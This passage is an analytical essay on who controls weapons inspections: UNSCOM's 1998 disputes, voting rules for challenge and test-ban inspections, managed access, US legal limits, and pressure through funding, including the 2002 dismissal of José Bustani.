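Indyk's testimony is good evidence that sponsoring states have aims besides inspection. He said that in January 1998 the administration advised caution because American military preparations were incomplete and it was Ramadan. It also wanted to keep the Council united and the sanctions in place. At the same hearing, James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, was harsher about other permanent members, saying that France wanted oil contracts and Russia wanted the billions Iraq owed it for weapons.

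Indyk replied that the United States and UNSCOM had the same long-term goal and that no country had done more to help. Both claims may well be true, but even the government that most wants Iraq disarmed can, in a particular week, care more about avoiding a confrontation. Inspectors have other interests too, including their reputations and the survival of their organisation. So the second premise supports giving inspectors the choice only if their other interests would distort that choice less than a sponsor's would.

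The third premise is about which searches a sponsor will stop. Indyk pointed out that other intrusive inspections went ahead in July with American support. At Iraq's air force headquarters, inspectors found a document suggesting that Iraq had used perhaps half as many chemical munitions against Iran as it had claimed, which left thousands unaccounted for. Woolsey answered that inspections do not come "by the pound, like beans". The units hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so a productive search was almost bound to be provocative, just as police investigating a head of state's bodyguards for drug smuggling would come very close to the head of state.

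Woolsey's point is persuasive, though the air force document shows that a valuable search did not always alarm Washington. Indyk had a better example in Ritter, who had told senators that he once objected to a planned search of Iraq's defence ministry because it would probably lead to a confrontation that UNSCOM's mandate could not support. Indyk asked why the secretary of state couldn't worry about that too. Inspectors can make political judgements about a site, as Butler also did. But Ritter was asking whether the search fell within the mandate, and he knew what it might find. A foreign minister who asks the same question also has alliances and a military timetable to protect.

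### Biden and Ritter on who should risk a war

The strongest opposition came from people who thought inspectors were making decisions about war. On 3 September 1998 Ritter testified to the Senate's armed services and foreign relations committees. Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on foreign relations, asked whether Ritter should be the one to decide "when to pull the trigger", as Ritter recalled in Truthdig's *My Letter From Joe Biden*. Biden said the decision to take the nation to war was "slightly above your pay grade". The people who made that decision had a harder job, he added, and "that's why they get the limos and you don't", according to The Intercept's *Joe Biden, Five Years Before Invasion, Said the Only Way of Disarming* (2020).

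Biden's tone overshadowed his argument. John McCain, a Republican senator, replied that he wished Congress had listened to someone of Ritter's pay grade during the war he had fought in. But Biden was right that a refusal could lead to fighting, and that an inspector would not have to answer to the families of the dead. He also said the United States might have to fight with far fewer allies than in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-U.N. Inspector Assails U.S. Policy*.

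Ritter told another senator that he did not presume to make decisions for the president or the secretary of state. He was asking the United States to do what it had said it would do. When Charles Robb suggested that the Security Council might see the consequences of a blocked inspection differently, Ritter asked which inspection Robb would like to stop, the one that led to a biological weapons plant or the one that led to hidden missiles.

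This answers a demand to cancel searches but not Biden's worry about war, because Ritter wanted more than permission to attempt them. He conceded that Iraq would probably have refused the August search, and argued that the United States should then have carried out the threats Clinton had made in April. Ritter also recalls telling Biden privately, later that month, that Iraq would cooperate only if it believed the alternative was its "imminent demise". If the sponsor must attack whenever Iraq shuts an inspector out, the inspector who chooses the site helps decide whether there is a war.

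Deciding whether to fight is separate from deciding which building to inspect. Those who bear the risk of war have a good claim to make the first decision, but this gives them no special claim to make the second. Hatt similarly writes that inspectors inform governments but do not decide what governments do, and that inspectors should not expect an automatic response or complain when they do not get one.

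Biden's scepticism about inspections went further than this. He told Ritter that no inspector could guarantee Iraq's disarmament while Saddam Hussein was in power, and that American soldiers would eventually have to remove him. Anyone who believes that will think a search brings little benefit and a large risk, and separating the two decisions would not change their mind.

### Power, accountability and advice

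Inspectors also need someone powerful behind them. By mid-September 1998, The Christian Science Monitor's *Weapons Showdown Goes Beyond Iraq* reported that Washington's apparent retreat from its threat of force had taken away UNSCOM's only real means of getting into suspected sites. A source close to UNSCOM told the paper, "we cannot do the job." Hatt likewise thinks a state will feel free to obstruct inspectors once it senses that they are acting only on their own behalf. This is a serious objection to making inspectors independent in enforcement or resources, and there is no good answer to it, because a body without such backing would get in only where it was welcome. But it does not follow that the states backing inspectors should choose which sites they inspect.

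Another worry is that nobody elected the inspectors. A head of inspections who chooses sites carelessly, or out of ambition, can do a great deal of harm before anyone stops him. Under Tierney's account of delegation, the Council can check him by changing the mandate or replacing him, which lets governments judge his record without approving each visit. But when the permanent members disagree, they may be unable to correct an inspector who has gone too far, so accepting operational independence means accepting some uncorrected mistakes. Tierney's examples of UNSCOM widening its own powers come partly from such disagreements.

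Indyk's main defence was that advice is different from an order. He said the administration had sometimes made "tactical suggestions" about timing and procedure, and that other Council members regularly did the same. When Brownback pressed him on whether the United States had asked to reschedule the July inspection, Indyk replied that it had only asked about the value of certain inspections.

Governments can properly advise inspectors. A government may know that a road is unsafe or that an informer is lying, and an inspector would be foolish not to listen. But its advice is harder to decline when it also supplies the inspector's aircraft. The decision is still the inspector's if he can reject a suggestion without losing support, but a polite question can put as much pressure on him as an order if he has reason to fear that the government will ignore his next request for intelligence. Secrecy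 adds to the problem because other Council members cannot object to advice they have not heard about.

### A sponsor's calculation

A simple inequality shows why even a well-meaning sponsor may stop a good search. Suppose that it backs a search only if:

chance of a find × value of the find > chance of refusal × cost of responding

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the chance of a find is 0.3 and a find is worth 10 to the sponsor, so the left side is 3. Suppose also that the chance of refusal is 0.5 and that the sponsor would lose 20 by responding, because it has promised to use force. The right side is then 10, which is larger, so the sponsor stops the search.

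Now suppose that a refusal no longer obliges the sponsor to act, and the cost falls to 2. The right side drops to 1, and the sponsor lets the search proceed, even though the building and the evidence are the same as before. Any cost below 6 would have had the same result. This supports separating the decision to inspect from the decision to respond, because a sponsor that stays free to choose its response has less reason to interfere with the search.

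Delay makes a search less worthwhile in this calculation, because inspectors are less likely to find anything as the lead gets older, while a refusal remains about as likely and as damaging. A sponsor that asks for a postponement may therefore find the search even less attractive on the new date.

A sponsor that wants a confrontation may also welcome the need to respond to a refusal, and so support a search that has little chance of finding anything. Ritter claims that this happened in December 1998, when the Clinton administration used out-of-date information about a Baath Party building to provoke a refusal. He also says that Iraq agreed to let the inspectors in, which is hard to reconcile with reports at the time that it had stopped them. His claim about the motive is unproven, but a sponsor with that motive would be as much of a problem as one that feared a crisis.

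The calculation so far leaves out the inspected state's reaction. If refusing has no consequences, Iraq will refuse more often. In the example, inspectors have a 0.6 chance of finding something once they are inside, but Iraq turns them away half the time, so the overall chance of a find is 0.3. If Iraq refuses nine times out of ten, that chance falls to 0.06. The left side is then 0.6 and the right side, even at the lower cost, is 1.8. The sponsor loses interest again, and the inspectors are free to choose which buildings to visit, but Iraq usually turns them away.

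In the autumn of 1998, Indyk told senators that the United States would respond on its own timetable, not Saddam Hussein's, which meant that an Iraqi refusal would no longer bring an automatic strike. This change gave Iraq little reason to end its August blockade of inspections before American forces prepared to attack in November, though it had not caused the blockade.

Sponsors can reduce the problem by finding responses that hurt the inspected state a lot and the sponsors little. Robb asked Indyk about penalties short of war for obstruction, such as wider no-fly zones or "no-drive" zones for Iraqi ground forces. Hatt thinks rewards mattered too, and that the Council should have lifted sanctions step by step in return for specific Iraqi actions instead of offering to lift them all at the end. Such measures might not have changed Saddam Hussein's behavior, but they would have given Washington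 an option between going to war and doing nothing. The same consideration applies to penalties for an AI developer that turns auditors away.

### Coercive inspections

In 2002 a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed the opposite approach to enforcement. Ekéus and several other former inspectors took part in its discussions, though not all of them agreed with the result. *Iraq: A New Approach* (Mathews, Boyd and colleagues, 2002) argued for making the response to a refusal so certain and so terrible that Iraq would never refuse. Jessica Mathews, Carnegie's president, called this approach "comply or else" inspections, where the "or else" was the overthrow of the Iraqi government.

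Charles Boyd, a retired US Air Force general, worked out the military side. A multinational force, mostly American, would wait on Iraq's borders with armoured cavalry, airborne troops and fighter aircraft. When the inspectors needed an escort, all Iraqi aircraft and ground forces in the area would have to stop moving, and the force could attack any that moved. In return, the United States would promise not to invade while the inspections were working.

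The plan gave the inspectors more operational independence than UNSCOM had ever had in practice. Their chairman would choose the place, time and length of each inspection without approval from New York, and decide whether soldiers should come along. The Council could dismiss him but should not interfere with his work. So although Mathews and Boyd opposed separating inspection from response, they agreed that inspectors should choose the sites.

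In terms of the inequality, they were betting that the chance of refusal was low. If the sponsor in the example loses 20 by responding, it will back a search only when that chance is below about 23 per cent. If responding means an invasion and the sponsor loses 200, the chance has to be below about 3 per cent. Boyd was confident that it would be, writing that Saddam Hussein, faced with a choice between inspection and invasion, "will relent".

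If Boyd was wrong, Biden's objection would have been much stronger, because an inspector's choice of building could then have led to a full-scale invasion. Boyd reserved invasion for a major incident or a pattern of obstruction, so someone would still have had to judge whether a locked door was major enough. The United States would have had a large say in that judgment, since it would have supplied most of the troops and probably the commander. The chairman would have had great freedom to choose sites but almost no control over resources, so the Americans could have undone that freedom by withholding resources.

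The threat also had to be conditional. Mathews thought that the United States could go on favouring a change of government in Baghdad, as it had for decades in Cuba, provided that it did not act on that preference while Iraq complied. She warned that if Iraq did not believe the United States would hold back, it would have no reason to let the inspectors work and good reason to keep any weapons it still had.

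## Who can start or stop an inspection

The legal texts that govern inspections differ on who can start one and how many governments it takes to stop one. A red-light rule lets an inspection go ahead unless a set majority of governments votes to stop it, while a green-light rule requires a set majority to approve it first. A sponsoring state that wants to block an inspection usually needs more allies under a red-light rule.

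### Iraq and the nuclear inspectors

Under Resolution 687, UNSCOM's chairman could designate a site without a vote. Governments that objected could overrule him only through a new Security Council decision, which any permanent member could veto. The United States, Russia or France could therefore have single-handedly protected a search that the others wanted to stop.

This was a very strong red-light rule, but it did not protect the raids planned for July and August 1998. Butler called them off himself, so the Council never had anything to vote on.

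In his essay for SIPRI, Ekéus proposes a permanent body under the Council with a similar role. It would decide on visits by IAEA teams to undeclared sites and investigate possible use of chemical or biological weapons. Its authority would come from Council decisions, so any permanent member could veto a mandate covering its own territory.

The IAEA can seek a special inspection without an accusation from any government. Its standard safeguards agreement allows this if the agency considers the information it has from a state insufficient to do its job. The agency must then consult the state, and needs the state's agreement to go beyond the places open to ordinary inspections. If the state refuses, the 35-member Board of Governors can declare access essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it. The agency has hardly ever used the procedure. North Korea refused a special inspection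 in 1993.

The Additional Protocol made visits to undeclared places more routine. The agency can request a visit when it has a question about a state's declarations, usually after giving the state a chance to explain. The Board does not vote on the request, and the short notice gives the state's allies little time to intervene. Allies who learn of the plan beforehand can still lobby the Director General.

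### Votes to stop and votes to start

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member state the right to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another member state to settle a suspicion that the second state is breaking the treaty. The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request meets the treaty's requirements, begins preparations and notifies the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team arrives at its border or airport.

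The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Stopping it takes three quarters of all the members, so 31 governments have to vote against the inspection. The Council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors.

Neither the accusing state nor the accused state takes part in the vote, but stopping the inspection still requires 31 votes. If both have seats on the Council, those votes must come from the other 39 members, so nine of them can block the decision by voting against it, abstaining or being absent. If neither has a seat, 11 members are needed to block it.

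The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, has a green-light rule. It is not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The treaty text published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing for its entry into force, lets a state request an on-site inspection to find out whether a nuclear explosion has taken place. An Executive Council of 51 members then has 96 hours to decide. At least 30 must vote in favour, so 22 members can block the inspection by withholding their votes. The requesting state and the state to be inspected cannot vote, so if both have seats, 20 other members are enough to block it.

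Once inspectors are at work, the test-ban treaty switches to a red-light rule, under which the inspection continues unless the Council votes to stop it. The inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and stopping them takes a vote by a majority of all members within 72 hours. The inspectors need a majority in favour to drill or to stay beyond the initial 60 days, for up to 70 more. If they recommend ending the inspection early, the Council needs 34 votes to overrule them.

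| Decision | Votes needed | How many members can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an UNSCOM search (Security Council, 15 members) | 9, with no veto | 7 by withholding their votes, or 1 permanent member by voting against |
| Stop a chemical challenge inspection (41 members) | 31 | 11, or 9 if both states concerned are members |
| Start a test-ban inspection (51 members) | 30 | 22, or 20 if both states concerned are members |
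| Stop a test-ban inspection after its progress report | 26 | 26, or 24 if both states concerned are members |
| Extend a test-ban inspection beyond 60 days | 26 | 26, or 24 if both states concerned are members |

To stop a challenge inspection, a powerful state would have to persuade 31 governments, within half a day, to go on record that the accusation is frivolous, abusive or plainly outside the treaty. It could stop a test-ban inspection by persuading 22 governments to abstain, and it would have four days to do so. Governments don't have to explain an abstention, and many would abstain as a small favour to an important ally.

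Green-light rules protect states from malicious requests. The test-ban treaty also guards against them by requiring that a request be based on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations or on technical information that a state has gathered lawfully. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with abuse mostly afterwards, when the Council reviews whether the accuser misused its right to request an inspection and can consider making it pay some of the cost. Later review seems a better way to discourage bad requests, because it does not give other governments an easy way to stop legitimate inspections.

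### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

Despite these favourable rules, no state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the Convention came into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any state requested a formal investigation of alleged use, a related procedure for suspected chemical attacks.

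Only a state can request a challenge inspection. In October 2025 the Director-General reminded the Council that his staff cannot start any investigation themselves (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). The red-light rule therefore protects an inspection only after some government has decided that the inspection is worth a diplomatic quarrel. In 1998 Albright had to talk Butler out of a search, and the story reached a newspaper. A foreign minister who wants to avoid a challenge inspection can simply not request one, which leaves no cancelled plan to leak.

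Requesting an inspection carries risks even for a government that is sure of its facts. The request must include the information behind the government's suspicion, which may expose an informant or a satellite's capabilities. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because someone has moved the evidence, the accuser has helped to clear the suspect. The accused state can also retaliate with its own request. These risks probably explain much of the reluctance to request inspections, though governments rarely discuss such calculations in public.

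Governments also have a gentler option. Under Article IX, one member can ask another to clear up a suspicion, and the other has ten days to answer. In October 2021, 45 mostly Western states used this procedure to ask Russia about the 2020 poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. An earlier plan for an OPCW technical mission to Russia had failed because Moscow and the organisation could not agree on its terms (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). Russia responded to the 45 states with accusations and questions of its own, and they had to ask again.

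Alexei Navalny died in 2024, and Western governments later accused Russia of killing him with epibatidine, a toxin found in poison dart frogs. In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom used a formal procedure to ask the OPCW's Executive Council to obtain an answer from Russia. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that Russia replied eight days after the request and that France sent another note in May.

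Russia argues that epibatidine falls outside the Convention, according to the Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* gives a reason to doubt this. Toxins come from living organisms, but most are also toxic chemicals, which the Convention covers. To stop a challenge inspection on these grounds, Russia would need 31 other governments to agree that the case was clearly out of scope, whereas in an exchange of letters it only has to repeat the argument. Still, a challenge inspection might not have helped much in this case, because inspectors need a place to search and two years had already passed since the death.

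The United States says that the Sudanese army used chemical weapons in 2024. In July 2026 its delegation told the Council that inspectors needed immediate and unrestricted access, and rejected Sudan's plan to investigate itself, as reported in Interfax's *США призвали организовать международные инспекции арсеналов химоружия в Судане*. The United States could have requested a challenge inspection on its own, without anyone's permission.

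By late November, however, the steps described in The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) were much milder: states had asked Sudan for clarification, and the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, had offered technical help with its national investigation. She was disappointed that Sudan had still not sent enough detail. That month the UK government, in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, asked Sudan to complete the investigation and share its findings. The delay did not come from a vote in The Hague, though there may be good reasons for caution, since inspectors would have to work in a country at war.

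Governments compete for seats on the Council. Sudan will lose its seat in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). In 2025 Britain opposed Russia's candidacy, arguing that a state that breaches the Convention should not help decide how to apply it (UK government, *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*). Keeping a suspected violator off the Council can affect the OPCW's other decisions, but it would hardly change the outcome for a challenge inspection, because the accused state cannot vote on it.

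OPCW teams have investigated suspected attacks under arrangements other than challenge inspections. Ukraine invited three technical assistance visits, which confirmed that CS, a riot control agent that the Convention bans as a weapon of war, was present on the battlefield. On 7 July 2025, Russia asked the OPCW for help with its own allegations against Ukraine. The OPCW held a meeting and sent written questions that month, received the answers in mid-September and wrote back on 3 October. Nearly three months after the request, Russia and the OPCW were still discussing what a response might involve, whereas a challenge inspection would have left 12 hours for objections.

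Even after a request succeeds, the inspected state could use gaps in practical arrangements to delay the team without openly refusing it. The Convention obliges members to give inspectors visas valid for at least two years, but the OPCW reported that by the end of May 2025 only 144 of 193 members had issued or promised these visas or did not require them. Fifty-one states had not named the places where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies.

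### Routine visits and yearly quotas

The OPCW has no such difficulty with routine inspections. It planned 200 visits to chemical plants in 2025 and had carried out 154, in 37 countries, by early October. These visits follow a yearly programme and imply no accusation, so no government has to use its influence to start one. This suggests that the need for a government to request a challenge inspection does more to prevent one than the threat of a vote to stop it. But routine inspectors go to plants that states have declared, and they would probably miss a secret one.

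A quota can make visits to military sites routine too. Under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, with at most ten at operational bases and at most eight at places that held only non-deployed weapons or launchers. The inspecting side did not have to justify its choice, and no council voted on it. Each government sent its own inspectors, so there was no international official to pressure. A government that suddenly stopped using its quota would also have had to explain why to critics at home.

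Quotas do not protect inspections if a state stops taking part. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Governments must also first agree on how many inspections to allow. In early 1963, according to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not ban underground tests.

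A quota leaves less to argue about once a treaty is in force, because each side knows how many visits it must accept. But if a suspicious event occurs in December and a government has already used its visits for the year, it has to wait, so it may hold some back in earlier months.

### What inspectors may see

After inspectors arrive, the inspected state can limit what they see through managed access, a set of arrangements for protecting secrets unrelated to the treaty. The annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers and have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the state restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that it is complying. For example, it might let inspectors swab the outside of a covered machine for traces of a banned chemical.

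The annex also gives the state up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let the inspectors into the site. With 12 hours' notice, the state has up to five days in total. The inspectors can watch the exits for part of this time, which makes it hard to drive away a stock of shells, but burning documents or wiping a computer is much easier.

Inspectors cannot override the state on the spot, but they can report what it did. Their final report, which goes to every member state, must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The test-ban treaty also requires a factual description of the access granted, and it forbids states from using the treaty's protections to conceal a violation.

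Few governments with military secrets would sign a treaty without something like managed access. Its weakness is that the inspected state makes the first judgement about which secrets are unrelated to the treaty. Powerful states have the most secret sites, so they have the most opportunities to use managed access.

### How powerful states limit inspections at home

Powerful states have gone further than managed access to protect their own facilities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, also the permanent members of the Security Council, have instead signed voluntary-offer agreements. Each state lists civilian facilities it is willing to open, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The state can later remove a facility from the list. The United States excludes facilities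 and activities of direct national security significance from both its offer and its Additional Protocol.

There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. Safeguards exist to show that a state is not turning civilian material into weapons, and showing this matters much less when the treaty allows the state to have weapons. Inspecting every American and Russian power station would also cost the IAEA a lot of money that it could use elsewhere. The offers were partly meant to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

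That argument does not work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the same weapons for everyone. The United States made exceptions for itself in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of October 1998. The act, now in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the country if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections* also requires permission for every inspection from a government office called the United States National Authority.

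If the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first obtain a criminal search warrant. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring. Inspectors would therefore need substantial evidence before a visit meant to test a suspicion. The warrant requirement is easier to defend than a presidential refusal because it follows from the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The test-ban treaty explicitly allows for such protections.

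Other provisions in the U.S. Code affect the inspectors more directly. An FBI special agent accompanies them, except at plants where the United States is destroying its chemical weapons. The president may object to an individual inspector, and no court can review the objection. The written notice of a challenge inspection must give the site's owner all appropriate evidence or reasons supplied by the accusing state. Before requesting an inspection, a government that relied on a secret informant at an American plant would have to consider whether the notice could expose the informant.

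The same law forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The OPCW maintains a network of designated laboratories in different countries, partly so that governments do not have to trust a single country's chemists. UNSCOM likewise had American, French and Swiss laboratories test Iraqi samples for VX. Only laboratories on American soil could analyze a sample taken in the United States, so other governments would have more reason to doubt a result that cleared an American site.

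Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to protect sensitive installations during a challenge inspection, but it does not let a head of government refuse one. A US president who refused an inspection, as American law allows, would therefore probably break the treaty. Other members could condemn the refusal and take it to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

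The United States does admit inspectors. American law makes it illegal to obstruct an authorised inspection, and OPCW staff visited a chemical weapons destruction plant in Kentucky in 2025 to check how it was disposing of waste. The restrictions would matter most if another government accused the United States of hiding something. As of July 2025, no one had requested a challenge inspection anywhere, so no American judge had needed to decide whether a foreign government's suspicion amounted to probable cause.

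## Who appoints the head, pays the bills and renews the mandate

A government can weaken an inspection body without objecting to any particular inspection. It can remove the body's head, withhold money or refuse to renew the mandate. In 2002, the United States had the head of the OPCW removed and threatened to withhold funding. Russia has used its veto in the UN Security Council to block renewal, in 2017 for the body investigating chemical attacks in Syria and in 2024 for the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea.

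### The campaign against José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had run the OPCW since it opened in 1997. In May 2000 its members re-elected him by acclamation, a year early and with American support, for a term lasting until 2005. In late January 2002 the United States began trying to remove him, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002). Together with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, it first asked Brazil to arrange his departure.

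When that failed, Washington issued a public paper on 1 March accusing Bustani of mismanaging money, undermining the Executive Council and threatening five states that had complained to him with punitive inspections of their industrial sites. It also objected to his offer of inspectors for work in Iraq, which it considered a matter for the Security Council.

On 18 March Donald Mahley, the American ambassador to the OPCW, met the US citizens on its staff. *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members*, an informal account circulated by Mills (2002), reports him saying that the United States would pay nothing more if Bustani stayed and was prepared to "bring the Organization down". It also says the European Union had told Bustani that he must resign for the good of the organisation, because the Americans would not give way. The account is one person's notes, but an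 OPCW official also told Brugger about implicit threats to withhold dues. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget.

The Executive Council voted that week on an American motion of no confidence. According to Stanič (2004), 17 members supported it, 5 opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion needed two thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so it failed.

The United States then called a special session of the Conference, in which every member state has a seat. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, as the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) records. Britain, Germany, Japan and India voted for dismissal, Brazil, China and Russia voted against, and France abstained.

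The 48 governments in favour were only a third of the OPCW's 145 members, but the Conference needed two thirds of those "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. In the Council, abstentions had counted against the motion. If 18 of the 43 abstaining governments had voted no in the Conference, Bustani would have kept his job.

### Why Washington wanted him out

In OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani told the Conference that his real offence was treating all members equally. He said he had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country, and that one member state had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report. He also defended his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, saying the members had told him to seek universal membership.

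If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors would have had their own legal basis for inspections there, and the United States could not have used its veto to stop them. This mattered in early 2002, when the Bush administration was claiming that Iraq still had chemical weapons. John Bolton, the US under-secretary of state, ran the campaign to remove Bustani. Bolton's former deputy Avis Bohlen said the idea did not come from him, but that Bustani's Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go", according to an Associated Press investigation in the Sun Journal.

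Bohlen is a useful witness because she did not support Bustani. She and Ralph Earle, another veteran of Bolton's bureau, thought Bustani should have consulted Washington about Iraq, and Earle complained about his management and his ego. Bolton said that Iraq was "completely irrelevant" to Bustani's responsibilities. An American official told Brugger that the last straw was instead Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee.

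Bustani also claimed that Bolton telephoned him in June 2001, spoke in a menacing tone, and wanted him to overlook some results of inspections in the United States and hire certain Americans. If this is true, Washington sought his removal after failing to influence his decisions directly. Bolton declined to comment to the Associated Press, and Bustani's account is the only evidence of what was said.

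The complaints about management had some basis. The US State Department said the OPCW was carrying out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections in 2002. That October the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, criticised the organisation's budgeting and management, according to the Acronym Institute's *OPCW Budget Problems Explored in Report to Congress* (2002). Bustani blamed the shortage of inspections on member states for approving too small a budget. He said the external auditor had found nothing wrong with the 2001 accounts, and that his critics had refused his offer of an independent inquiry.

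Such an inquiry might have shown how much of the trouble was Bustani's fault. Without one, governments had to choose between Washington's account and his while worrying about the organisation's income. The British government told Parliament that he had lost the confidence of a significant number of Council members, and that the Convention's long-term health came first (Hansard (2002)). That may have been an honest judgement of his management, but a government could reasonably have concluded the same about a competent director whose organisation the largest contributor had threatened to bankrupt.

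In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (2002), Mahley offered evidence that Bustani was less independent than he seemed. He quoted a document dated 5 April, which he said only the United States had received. It offered to replace Gee with an American "freely chosen by the United States" if that would make the special session unnecessary. That same day, Bustani wrote to every foreign minister that he would give the big contributors no special treatment.

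Bustani called the accusation slanderous. If he did make the offer, it reflects badly on him, but it also shows why a director's job security matters to inspections. A director who fears dismissal can offer senior posts, and perhaps other favours, to keep the job.

### The ruling of the ILO tribunal

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a four-year term for the Director-General and has no procedure for ending it early. The OPCW's legal adviser concluded that members therefore could not dismiss him (OPCW, *Note by the Director-General*, 2002). The adviser also relied on Article VIII, which forbids governments from trying to influence the Director-General in his work. The United States compared the member states to shareholders. Its ambassador said that the Director-General "serves at their pleasure", although he should have reasonable freedom to manage (Mahley, *Statement by Ambassador Donald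 A. Mahley*, 2002).

Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 its judges ruled his dismissal unlawful and called the American allegations "extremely vague". They held that international civil servants must not become vulnerable to political pressure. Bustani had not asked for his job back, so the tribunal awarded him his unpaid salary and €50,000 in damages.

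By then Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat, had held the post for a year. The OPCW also had to pay the award, so the cost fell on all its members, including Brazil, which had voted against the dismissal. Before the Conference voted, three ambassadors had estimated that ending the contract would cost €217,335.12, while the annual American contribution was about €12 million.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* points out that the head of an international organisation is one of its political officers as well as an employee. Judges can compensate an employee fairly easily, but they are less used to overruling a decision the member states took collectively. The judgment makes a similar dismissal legally embarrassing and mildly expensive. But even a broad reading would not protect an inspection, because the judgment came 15 months after Bustani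 had left.

### Dues, arrears and voluntary money

The OPCW and the IAEA get most of their money from assessed contributions, yearly dues that each member owes by treaty, scaled mainly to national income. The United States pays the largest share in both, including roughly a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. A government is not supposed to attach conditions to its dues, but it can pay late or not at all, and the organisation has no way to collect.

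A member usually loses its vote once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two full years. Several small states could not vote on Bustani's future for this reason. Mahley threatened to withhold the second half of the American dues for 2002 and all of those for 2003. That was about a year and a half's worth, not enough alone for the United States to lose its vote. The rule is hard on poor states that fall far behind, but does little to stop a rich one from delaying payment for a shorter time to apply pressure.

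Mahley's threat covered dues, voluntary payments and the fees that states with chemical weapons owe for the inspection of their own stockpiles. If a state stops paying those fees, the inspectors lose income and may also have to cut their visits to it.

Bustani asked the Conference whether six million euros, the unpaid half of the American dues for 2002, was too high a price for the organisation's independence. The sum was not large when divided among the other members, who could have covered it for a year. But he feared that other governments might also withhold money, which could have doubled the shortfall.

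He also warned that dismissing him would not solve the shortage. By his estimate, the 2003 budget had to grow by more than 20 per cent to pay for the inspections members had ordered, but the main contributors would accept no more than 10 per cent. A tight budget attracts much less attention than a threat to stop paying. It reduces the number of inspections without changing the mandate or requiring any government to object to a particular site.

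Voluntary contributions give donors more say, because donors can choose what to fund and stop at the end of any year. The IAEA relied partly on voluntary money to monitor the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and the OPCW has paid for much of its work in Syria from a trust fund. Some inspections would not have happened without this money. But inspectors who need new contributions every year have a reason to stay on good terms with donors, and a state under inspection can point to the donor list when it disputes the findings.

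The United Nations has had a severe cash shortage since 2025, largely because the United States and other big contributors have paid late or not in full. Unpaid dues to its regular budget stood at about $1.6 billion at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned of financial collapse. The shortage affects the expert panels that monitor UN sanctions, which draw on the regular budget. The IAEA and the OPCW have their own budgets, so it does not directly take money from their inspectors, but they depend on many of the same governments and are also exposed to late payment.

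### Paying inspectors from Iraqi oil

UNSCOM began without an approved budget. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, Ekéus reported to the Council in October 1991 that he had no assurance of adequate funds. He had to spend much of his time asking governments for money, which the UN matched from Iraqi assets frozen in the United States. The Washington Institute's description of UNSCOM as kept financially independent by the Council fits only its later years.

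UNSCOM's funding changed in 1996, when Iraq accepted Resolution 986. The resolution allowed Iraq to sell oil through an account controlled by the UN and to spend most of the proceeds on food and medicine. The inspectors received 0.8 per cent of the revenue, so UNSCOM could pay for aircraft and other services that governments had been lending it. UNMOVIC, which the Council set up under Resolution 1284, inherited this income.

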